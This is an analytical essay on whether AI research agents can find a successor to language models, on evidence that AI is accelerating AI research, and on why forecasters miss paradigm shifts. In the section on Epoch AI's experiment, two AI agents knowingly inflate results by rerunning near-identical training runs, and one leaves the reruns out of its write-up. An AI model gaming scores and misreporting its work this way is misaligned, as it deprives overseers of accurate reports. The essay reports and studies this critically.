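The figure for Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, comes from *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), the one for AMI Labs from Tech Times, and the others from Transformer. Investors probably would not have given AMI Labs, which had no plan for revenue, over $1 billion if ChatGPT had not made AI look so valuable. The rivals also use hardware that the AI boom helped to develop. Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, reports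 that Ineffable will run on Google's cloud with Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper, to study new designs.

Chollet's supporters can reasonably reply that the sums in the table add up to about $6.4 billion, while the four biggest cloud companies spent roughly $400 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025, much of it for AI. Most of the money for alternatives has also gone to people who were famous before the boom, for ideas they already had. That does little for an unknown student with a strange idea, the person Chollet seemed most worried about. And if Byrnes is right that brain-like AGI needs very little computation, better chips did nothing to bring it closer.

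Whether there was a delay depends on whether language models lead to AGI, and later events have weakened part of what Chollet said on that question in the 2024 interview. Dwarkesh Patel said some of his friends thought deliberate reasoning would be fairly easy to add within a couple of years, by rewarding chains of reasoning that ended in correct answers. Chollet replied that this was "the very hard and unobvious part". Three months later, OpenAI released its first reasoning model, trained by reinforcement learning. This could be considered the new idea Chollet had been asking for, although he had blamed OpenAI for holding such ideas back.

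Chollet has since revised some of his views. When OpenAI's o3 scored up to 87.5% on his original puzzles in December 2024, he called it a "surprising and important step-function increase" in what AI could do. A year later, Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization". This criticism is narrower than his earlier one of language models, because it does not rule out reasoning models and agents. His laboratory, Ndea, is working on combining neural networks with program search.

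## Could language models find their own successor?

Language models could lead to AGI without becoming AGI themselves, if their research produces the method that replaces them. In that case, they would not have been a detour, even if Byrnes is right that no language model will ever found a company and run it for years.

Faster research may not be enough to find a successor to language models. Most AI research improves a known method, for instance by choosing better training text or making training code run faster. Inventing a new paradigm is a different kind of work. A model could be very good at improving known methods but unable to propose a replacement for them, so evidence of one ability isn't necessarily evidence of the other.

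### Patel's comparison with mathematics

Early in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind in large part because of AI's progress in mathematics. In his November essay, he argues that machine-learning research resembles the part of mathematics in which AI excels.

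Models do best on well-defined problems whose answers a program can check. They can work on a problem for far longer than a person would, and they can connect ideas from combinations of fields that few people know. Patel accepts Toby Ord's objection that mathematics also needs new questions and new fields, since inventing group theory mattered more than settling any single conjecture. But he says the priorities are reversed at AI companies, which want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. An experiment can measure that, and the companies can use the change without understanding why it works. Patel thinks the machine learning equivalent of grinding through minor conjectures would be enormously valuable, even though such work does little for mathematics.

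Patel takes his historical example from Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who argues in an unfinished blog post that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier. The transformer is built around attention, which lets a network draw directly on any earlier word instead of relying on a running summary updated one word at a time. Patel points out that before 2017 many researchers already saw attention as a way to carry information across long texts and to process them in parallel. A system that had read all their papers and could keep trying combinations of ideas without tiring might have invented the transformer sooner.

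The dates make this plausible, though two years is probably close to the limit. Researchers added attention to a translation network in 2014. Residual connections, which let each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it, followed in December 2015. Layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, came in July 2016. An inventor in mid-2015 would have needed substitutes for both, and cruder ones existed. Hindsight also makes the right combination look easier to find than it was. There are about 2.1 million ways to choose five ideas from a list of 50, so an automated researcher would need either good judgment or a test that takes very little compute.

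The transformer was an improvement rather than a new paradigm, so even if Douglas is right, his case is evidence that AI could speed up known lines of work. It also shows that such work can lead further than anyone intended. Google's researchers wanted better translation, and their design made GPT-3 practical. Agents looking for cheaper training might likewise find a component that makes some neglected kind of learning work for the first time.

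### Choosing what to measure

Patel answered his critics later in November. One of them, Cindy Wu, had objected that "climbing a metric involves defining it". She argued that most of the work of making AGI is turning fuzzy ideas into something formal that a system can improve at without gaming the score, and that much of this happens through the data and practice tasks. She wrote that Patel skips the hard part by saying that AI will automate the data.

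Patel replies that pretraining already has a good measure, the loss on text the model hasn't seen. For intelligence in general, he suggests measures that don't assume any particular method, such as how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematics problems it solves, or how quickly a system that has read nothing written after 1700 could work out general relativity. He adds that real advances in learning show up on many measures at once. For example, the transformer also turned out to generate images well, and reasoning models, which developers first tuned on school mathematics and simple code, are now useful in many other fields.

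A search guided by a fixed measure can find improvements, but larger changes of method have sometimes not shown up on the measure in use. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, so a search for lower loss would have given no reason to prefer o3. In Go, a search for better prediction of professional moves would have rejected AlphaGo Zero in favor of a network that AlphaGo Zero easily beat. In both cases, people had to decide that something other than the existing measure mattered.

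Patel's broader tests avoid that mistake, but they would be a poor guide to a new paradigm in its early stages. Language models already score 100% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 with the right software around them. A new kind of learner would at first fail all three tests, and a score of zero doesn't tell a researcher which of a hundred failing ideas to keep. (The relativity test may also be too hard to be informative. Einstein relied on geometry that Riemann developed in the 1850s.)

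On data, Patel replies that public training sets improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic text. Machine-learning researchers did that work without being experts in the subjects the text covered, so an AI that was good only at machine learning could do it too. This argument seems right for pretraining but is less convincing for reinforcement learning, which needs tasks that can be scored reliably, and nobody has an easy, reliable way to score how well an AI runs a company.

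In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, describes a possible failure in which AI becomes extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or training task, but a persistent gap remains between those tasks and the real world. He considers this unlikely because reinforcement learning already carries over to tasks outside the training set.

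A less technical objection came from a reader who uses AI at work every day and doesn't see what Patel sees. Patel largely agrees about the work, saying that current models are worse than people at almost everything and that their inability to learn on the job makes them less productive. His argument needs only AI research to be an exception. If models become good enough at it, he expects a single year to bring as much progress as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and the other abilities to follow. So neither the reader's experience nor large productivity gains in ordinary programming settle whether he is right about research.

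### How much faster is Anthropic?

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, working the hours of about 2.5 full-time employees, studied the company from the inside for eleven weeks ending on October 29. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

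Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR compared the growth of Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025. The recent pace was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR's overall judgment is "around twice", and it would not be surprised if the truth were nearer 1.3 or 3.

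METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 years' worth of progress, measured at the old pace, that Anthropic now makes each year, and everything else supplies about 0.2. This split is much less certain than the total. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, but thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports that caution. By April it had found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, which it attributed to reasoning models, a change of method devised by people.

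The total is also open to doubt. The speedup falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its older models look weak. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models to its internal benchmarks and so inflates its scores. It also suggests that Mythos was just a larger model and that its jump might not last. METR saw the figures for training computation, so its view should count for more on that point.

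Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Including recent internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes that argument hard to defend. The result surprised well-informed people such as Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

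In September 2026, Ramez Naam, a technology writer and investor, published a sceptical essay titled "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?", and METR's figures don't settle the question. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next, so a faster pace alone isn't enough. Suppose AI starts at double its old pace, and the pace doubles again each time AI makes the progress that used to take two years. The first step takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, so an endless series of steps would fit into two years. If the pace doubles only once, each year brings just two years' worth of progress at the old rate.

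About a year of data is hardly enough to tell these cases apart. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounded, and calls this the naive extrapolation. Anthropic's safety policy counts acceleration as "dramatic" if progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold, but Anthropic told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it.

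Other figures from the companies are more striking than METR's but harder to interpret. According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. At OpenAI, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from using about $1,000 worth a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. The OpenAI figure measures how much researchers use the agents, not what the research produces. Claude's share could in principle reach 100% at a company that only refined language models.

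Anthropic also reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The overall speedup in research can be much smaller, because researchers also spend time deciding what to try, waiting for experiments and working out what they mean. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the work would take 0.5 + 0.5/8, or about 0.56, of the time it took before, a speedup of about 1.8 times.

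John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI now at Thinking Machines, makes the same point in Patel's debate. A model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times more productive, because whatever the model does badly then limits the work. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* applies a demanding definition to Anthropic's earlier talk of a fourfold gain, under which AI would have to be as useful as having every employee do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

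All these figures are about speeding up known lines of work. A benchmark index can't show whether progress came from a new idea or from better-run experiments, and no public evidence suggests that Claude has proposed a different way of building AI. Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that the speedup rose from about threefold with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52-fold with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The improvement is large, but the goal of the task is a single number and the method of training stays the same.

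### When agents had to supply the idea

Epoch AI tested invention more directly. In an experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to develop a new technique for the training that follows pretraining. The experiment compared their techniques with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but no internet access.

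Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain when judged generously. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time it achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping good scores. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will on average beat the mean by about 1.5 points, even when the technique does nothing. The models' working shows that they knew this would inflate their scores, and Fable 5 described some reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol's write-up didn't mention the reruns. This is the gaming that Wu warned about, and it occurred on a task with a clear numerical goal, where Patel's argument should be strongest.

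Two newer models probably had the human method in their training data, and they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method from memory, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. So the agents had trouble getting a good idea to work as well as coming up with one. Getting it to work requires judging whether a failed experiment means the idea is wrong or the code is.

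Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested AI agents on research that had no numerical score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training set. For each question, Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and rented processors to write a paper answering it. The researchers who had written the unpublished papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

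The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the twelve collaborators surveyed beforehand had not expected. But they lacked judgment. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, the most ambitious first, and dropped them after small, weak tests. In the study of personas, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

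The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds and found many of the flaws that Kirgis and colleagues later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues see reinforcement learning as a possible remedy, with a reliable AI judge of research supplying the reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

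Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers to their own questions. But the results were so poor that bias probably doesn't explain them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software also produced nearly all the same failures. Unlike Owen and Bye, the researchers found no significant gaming, perhaps because there was no score to raise with another run.

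Neither experiment required agents to find a new paradigm. Epoch AI wanted an improvement to reinforcement learning for language models, and the two unpublished papers were good conference research within existing fields. If agents fail at these tasks, they are unlikely to manage something harder. However, both experiments mostly used models from the middle of 2026 and budgets that would be tiny for a large company, and Owen and Bye themselves say that progress has been exceptionally fast. Still, more computation alone would not stop agents from abandoning the most ambitious idea after a few hours.

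### Is a language model more than a research tool?

Byrnes was replying to this line of thought when he compared language models with PyTorch in *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that language models will help people find the next paradigm but won't find it themselves. He adds that he might not care much if he were wrong, because his main concern is what happens after the discovery, whoever makes it.

METR's assessment is compatible with this, since a tool can double the speed of research without contributing an idea. The comparison with PyTorch is harder to maintain for an agent that chooses experiments, runs them and decides what to do next. The agents in both experiments did this badly, but unlike a software library, such agents can become better researchers.

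One of Byrnes's own examples, causal inference, gives a better reason for doubt. He says people were widely confused about how to work out what causes what from data until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others provided a simple framework. The field had lacked a clear way to state its questions, and a higher score on an existing test would not have supplied one. If the next paradigm depends on a similar insight, Patel's comparison with checkable mathematics does not apply.

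Other parts of Byrnes's view make the search look easier for language models. He thinks progress towards AGI comes from researchers who experiment with small models and publish the results, and that training a human-level system might take only one gaming GPU. Experiments that small are cheap. Epoch AI gave each agent enough computing time to keep one processor busy for about four months, and a large company could pay for thousands of such attempts at once. The agents have also read the published theories of the cortex, although these conflict. If an important algorithm is a combination of known ideas, as Douglas thinks the transformer was, language models should have a good chance of finding it.

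Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the AI company Baseten, asks in Patel's debate how far the current recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If small steps lead from one to the other and each improves the score, automated researchers could get there without deciding to look for a new paradigm. But if every path goes through methods that do worse at first, someone has to persist with them despite the results. Neural networks needed this persistence. The training method they still use became widely known in 1986, but AlexNet didn't come until 2012.

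An experiment in the spirit of Patel's relativity test would test this more directly. Developers could train a capable model only on text from before the end of 2016, when AlphaGo was the most famous AI system and nobody had published the transformer, and ask it to find a more general kind of AI. If it proposed training a very large network to predict ordinary text, and its small experiments gave good reason to continue, it would have done something close to inventing a paradigm. If it used its resources to make AlphaGo better at Go, Byrnes's comparison with PyTorch would seem about right.

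## Why might forecasters miss the next paradigm shift?

Hardly anyone working on AI at the end of 2016 expected language models to become the next leading kind of AI. Forecasters can misjudge how fast a known method will improve, or they can expect the wrong method. Only the second mistake means missing a paradigm shift, but errors about speed are much easier to measure, so most of the available numbers are about speed.

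### Go before AlphaGo

Rémi Coulom wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs before AlphaGo, and pioneered the Monte Carlo tree search that AlphaGo used. In 2014 a journalist asked him when a program would beat a top professional without a head start. He said "maybe ten years", and added that he did not like to make predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. In January 2016, after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, Scientific American reported that many people had expected such a win to take at least another ten years. David Fotland, who wrote another Go program, told the magazine that the leap was "completely unexpected and unprecedented".

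Others came much closer. Brundage (2016) recalls in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, predicted in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, one year too early. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, so the common claim that experts thought Go was a decade away rests on a few well-known quotations.

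The pessimists were wrong about the date, but the method was not a complete surprise. Researchers at Facebook and the makers of the program Zen were already adding neural networks to tree search. About a year before AlphaGo's victory, game AI experts at a meeting had agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress.

### The laboratories and the transformer

The projects DeepMind and OpenAI pursued between 2016 and 2019 are the best guide to what they expected to lead to AGI. DeepMind went from Go to chess, shogi and StarCraft II. According to Brundage, Demis Hassabis argued that AlphaGo was a more general advance than the chess computer Deep Blue because AlphaGo used general-purpose techniques. OpenAI's goals in 2016 included a household robot, an agent that understood language, and a single agent that could play many games. That December it released Universe,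 which let agents practice on more than a thousand games, websites and other programs. By the end of 2019 its agents had beaten the world champions at Dota 2, and it had trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube.

Language was one of the research goals, and OpenAI published the first GPT in 2018, but most of the famous projects trained agents in games and simulations. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. Games and robotics then advanced more slowly than the researchers had predicted, while language and programming advanced faster.

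The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, *Attention Is All You Need*, presented it mainly as a better method of translation. Its main result was a score of 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, more than two points above the best earlier systems, after three and a half days of training on eight processors. The researchers also tried it on sentence parsing and planned to extend it to images, audio and video, but they did not suggest that a much larger version, trained to continue ordinary text, might answer questions or write software. Readers had little reason to expect that from a two-point gain in translation.

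### Language-model benchmarks, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Participants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by June 30, 2022. One test, MATH, contains competition problems for strong high-school students, and the best score on it was then 6.9%. The others were the multiple-choice exam MMLU, a test of recognizing actions in video, and a test of classifying images altered to fool the system.

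| Best score by June 30, 2022 | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Both language results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The prizes were small, but a better-paid group also underestimated progress. Steinhardt paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026, and the 2022 result was already near the 75th percentile of its forecast. Steinhardt himself had expected slower progress than the contestants did.

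The MATH result came from one model, Minerva, which Google announced on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the same forecasters would have looked too optimistic.

Forecasts improved in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own predictions for the following June, and *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that they held up well. The best MATH score, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th. But Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. In a separate tournament, AI experts did better than "superforecasters", generalists with strong records in other fields. In the first round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance of a MATH score above 55% by 2024, and models passed 55% a year early.

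These errors were mostly about the speed of progress, since everyone knew the tests would be run on language models. Forecasters still make such errors. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores a set of forecasts made in January. The forecast for the length of software tasks AI could do was already too low by March.

### Why a change of method is hard to see coming

A trend line describes only the methods that produced its data. The researchers who created MATH saw accuracy rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that if the trend continued, models would need better algorithms and not just scale. They were partly right. Minerva was a large model, but Google had also trained it on a great deal of mathematical text, had it write out its working, and took the most common of many answers. The models behind the trend hadn't used these methods. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects the next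 paradigm to depart even further from the methods behind today's curves of performance against computation, making those curves irrelevant.

Benchmarks also mislead forecasters, because people design them around what current systems do. When GPT-3 appeared, researchers usually fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on thousands of examples of each task. On SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests, the best system trained that way scored 89.0. GPT-3 scored 71.8 with only 32 examples of each task and no change to its weights. Anyone who looked only at the ranking would have missed that one model could now attempt nearly any task from a short description. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* recalls that many researchers called the GPT-3 paper a disappointment.

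Forecasting surveys have this problem too. About half of the survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covered benchmarks related to AI research, and the rest covered effects such as cyberattacks, revenue and public opinion. A participant could get every question right without knowing which method would come next. One reader of Ruthenis's bear case suggested tests that depend less on the method, such as enrolling a model in a remote university and seeing whether it graduates. A researcher at METR liked the idea but noted that a degree takes people years, while current benchmark tasks take hours.

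New methods also tend to look weak at small scale. Brundage notes that with 48 ordinary processors and one graphics processor, AlphaGo's rating was about 2,200, only slightly above the best older programs. With 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, it rated well over 3,000. If DeepMind had been a small university group, it might have published AlphaGo as a modest improvement. Gwern reread old papers and found it painful how many had the right idea, such as training one model on both text and images, but lacked the data and computation to make it work. At the time, those systems performed worse than slightly adjusted versions of a standard image network.

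Attention and money go to whatever already works. DeepMind's Gato, a 2022 model that could chat, play games and control a robot arm, had no direct successor for years. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, ChatGPT's success led Google to merge its AI laboratories and concentrate on a rival language model. An unfunded idea produces no results for forecasters to notice. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to get little attention until it can do something language models can't. He compares it to probabilistic programming, which most people in AI ignore even though it beats a few benchmarks and has a few commercial uses.

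Forecasters can also underestimate how much money a working method will attract. In the same 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. GPT-4, which finished training while the tournament was under way, cost more than $100 million.

Experts are also handicapped by knowing their own approach best. Coulom and Fotland understood better than almost anyone how hard it was to make their kind of Go program stronger, but that knowledge helps predict when the next advance will come only if it comes from the same kind of program. Douglas Hofstadter, who spent decades on programs that draw analogies, said after ChatGPT's release that he had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything even remotely like a human mind. Expertise seems to help more when the method stays the same, as it did in the 2023 forecasts.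 The same caution applies to people who build language models and to the mostly academic respondents in the AAAI survey.

### Picking one idea out of 200

Weak early signals make it hard to identify a new paradigm even for someone who looks at every candidate. Suppose researchers are working on 200 unusual ideas, exactly one of which will succeed. A small experiment gives promising results for 80% of ideas that will succeed and for 10% of those that will fail. On average it flags 0.8 successes and 19.9 failures, so the chance that a flagged idea is the right one is

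0.8 / (0.8 + 19.9) ≈ 0.039

or about 4%. The experiment is useful, since each idea started with a chance of 0.5%. But a critic who dismisses every promising result will be right about 96% of the time, and will probably have an excellent reputation when the important one comes along.

Even if the experiment flagged the successful idea every time, the chance that a flagged idea is the successful one would rise only to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% instead would raise it to 29%. A second, independent experiment with the original error rates would raise it to about 24%. But small experiments are rarely independent, because an idea that works on toy problems and fails on large ones will pass the second toy problem too.

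The numbers are invented, and nobody knows that exactly one idea will succeed, but the example shows why it can be much easier to predict that a new method will come than to predict which one. A funder who backed all 21 or so flagged ideas would have an 80% chance of backing the right one, while a forecaster who had to pick a single idea would almost certainly be wrong.

### Byrnes's messenger to 2018

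In October 2025, Byrnes replied to a writer who thought it extremely unlikely that a new paradigm could go from conception to AGI within seven years. He asked the writer to imagine hearing in 2018 that a kind of AI which almost nobody took seriously, and which amounted to a paper or two, would attract hundreds of billions of dollars in investment and 40,000 papers within seven years. The best AI of 2018 could not pass an eighth-grade science test, but this kind would pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Byrnes said anyone would have called this prediction absurd, but it came true.

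The writer was not persuaded, because a lot of progress in seven years may still not be enough to reach AGI, and Byrnes himself doesn't think language models have reached it. The length of time also depends on which dates are chosen. More than 40 years passed between an early form of backpropagation in 1970 and AlexNet.

Byrnes also picked his example knowing how it turned out. The start of his description would have fitted many other obscure lines of research in 2018, but the rest would have been false for nearly all of them. It would have been reasonable for a listener to doubt the story about any particular paper, just as it was for the critic of the 200 ideas. The example also makes language models sound more obscure than they were, because in late 2018 Google's BERT, another transformer pretrained on a lot of text, was already breaking records on language tests.

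Still, the thought experiment is a good answer to the claim Byrnes was attacking. The writer who made that claim conceded that "extremely unlikely" had come from intuition, and the same intuition would have led them to reject an accurate account of 2025. Byrnes said he would start closer to even odds.

### What Gwern and Kokotajlo saw in advance

When GPT-3 appeared in May 2020, Gwern argued in "The Scaling Hypothesis" that larger models would keep improving, as GPT-3 had over GPT-2. Half a year later the GPT-3 paper had won an award and, according to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, researchers were quick to claim they had predicted the result all along. In 2022 Gwern correctly expected video generation to be the next field where scaling would succeed.

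Gwern also predicted that there would be at least one shift nobody had foreseen. His precedent was diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Researchers had proposed the idea in 2015, but it attracted little attention until a paper in June 2020, after which it quickly became the leading way to generate images. Gwern had never seen anyone explain, even afterwards, why people should have expected this. So he predicted the growth of a method that had already begun to work, and left a blank space for whatever he couldn't predict. (He later decided that the surprise had been the popularity of ChatGPT, which was a new product more than a new method.)

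Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He says in an interview, *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), that he kept asking what the obvious next step was. He reasoned that once a model predicted text well, developers would train it to produce useful text, making it a chatbot. Next they would let it write "notes to self" on the way to an answer, and then set up groups of models that check one another's work, which he called bureaucracies. Reasoning models and teams of agents have since appeared. He also expected that in 2023 training would cost over $100 million and revenue would be large enough to cover it, and that by 2025 interest would shift from larger models to models that run for longer.

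Some of his major predictions were wrong. AI propaganda did not split the internet into separate political camps, and new chip factories did not end the chip shortage in 2024. *Introducing AI 2027* adds that AI first beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, not in 2025 as he predicted. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* scores his predictions for correctness and difficulty, and rates them very impressive overall but less accurate for the later years.

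Kokotajlo's mistake about Diplomacy is the most relevant to forecasting changes of method. He thought developers would create agents by combining language models with the game-playing systems of the 2010s, and would train the models on games. Developers did combine the two, but they trained the models on mathematics, programming and web research. He foresaw a change of method because both of its ingredients already existed in 2021. Forecasting by looking for the obvious next step works much less well for a paradigm that nobody has started to develop.

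### Do the curves break?

Some measures of progress hardly depart from their trend when the method changes. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the year-end rating of the best program on a long-running list and expresses any jump above the trend in years of normal progress. If ratings usually rise by 50 points a year, for example, a program 200 points above the trend counts as a four-year jump. The study found one jump of four years, in 2008, and none of ten years or more.

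In the discussion of Ruthenis's bear case, the METR researcher said much the same about language models. A graph of their loss over time shows no sudden drop when the transformer arrived, and at most a steeper slope afterwards. Ruthenis plausibly suggested that this is because a new technology usually starts out worse than the old one, improves while few people are watching, and spreads once it is slightly better. The best available performance can then rise smoothly even when a different kind of machine replaces the old one, as happened when cars replaced horses. A forecaster could therefore predict performance correctly and still be completely wrong about the method.

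Published Go ratings jumped when AlphaGo appeared at professional level, because the best earlier programs had been strong amateurs. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, says that AlphaGo contained little new technology but "broke trends on Go performance". Brundage thinks the jump would be smaller after adjusting for hardware and effort. AlphaGo was barely ahead of its rivals on modest hardware, and DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project while Facebook had one or two.

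Yamashita's forecast was partly lucky. It also seems to suggest a smooth trend, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol only a year later than he had calculated, but progress slowed after 2011, and he would probably have predicted a later date if he had redone the calculation in early 2015. The older record is too sparse to show whether the trend was smooth, because early programs seldom played in human tournaments and so had no ratings, as Fotland warns in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. It remains unclear whether AlphaGo broke from the trend after adjusting for hardware and effort, and outside observers in 2015 couldn't have used that adjustment because they didn't know what DeepMind was spending.

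### Biological anchors

The longest-running dispute here is whether anyone can forecast AGI without knowing how people will build it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to do so in a report known as "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train a system able to transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it. She based the amount of computation on several comparisons with biology. One group started from the computation a human brain performs and varied how far ahead the system would have to plan, from seconds to years. Another, far larger estimate covered the computation performed by all the brains in evolutionary history. She weighted these estimates, then projected spending, the price of computation and the efficiency of algorithms. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by Scott Alexander, gives her results as a 10% chance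 of such a system by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Yudkowsky objected that the computation required depends on the method, and that unforeseen paradigm shifts would make such calculations obsolete. In his critique, an imaginary Open Philanthropy replies that new paradigms could only bring AGI sooner, so its estimate would still be a soft upper limit on the date. Yudkowsky grants "some justice to that", but maintains that the limit reveals very little about when AGI will come. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that the report was meant to put bounds on the date rather than pinpoint it, and did not have to assume that AGI would come from modern machine learning.

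An upper limit of this kind holds only if the known method would eventually work. If language models could not become AGI with any amount of computation Cotra considered, AGI would require a new paradigm and could also arrive later than she estimated.

Alexander looked back at the dispute in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 update assumed that effective computation would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander puts the growth needed at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take nearly 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. The full model is more complicated, because growth in spending eventually slows. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the estimate for AGI moved to 2030.

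Most of the error came from Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year. It turned out to be about 200%. Her main source found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's 2012 performance at recognizing images had halved every 16 months, a gain of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers can't directly optimize for a task that no system has yet done. Later research found that gains are much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part than on any other. Marius Hobbhahn, another researcher, had criticized the model for using fixed values where it should have used ranges, which made it overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical estimate.

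Cotra has so far been closer to right about the method. Progress has come mostly from more computation and from algorithms whose effect researchers can express as a multiple of computation, and the major shift Yudkowsky expected has not happened. Yudkowsky looks closer on the date, though. He had argued that AGI would come before the 2050s, either because deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or because people would find something better, and Alexander thinks the first happened. His judgment is generous to Yudkowsky, because AGI has still not arrived.

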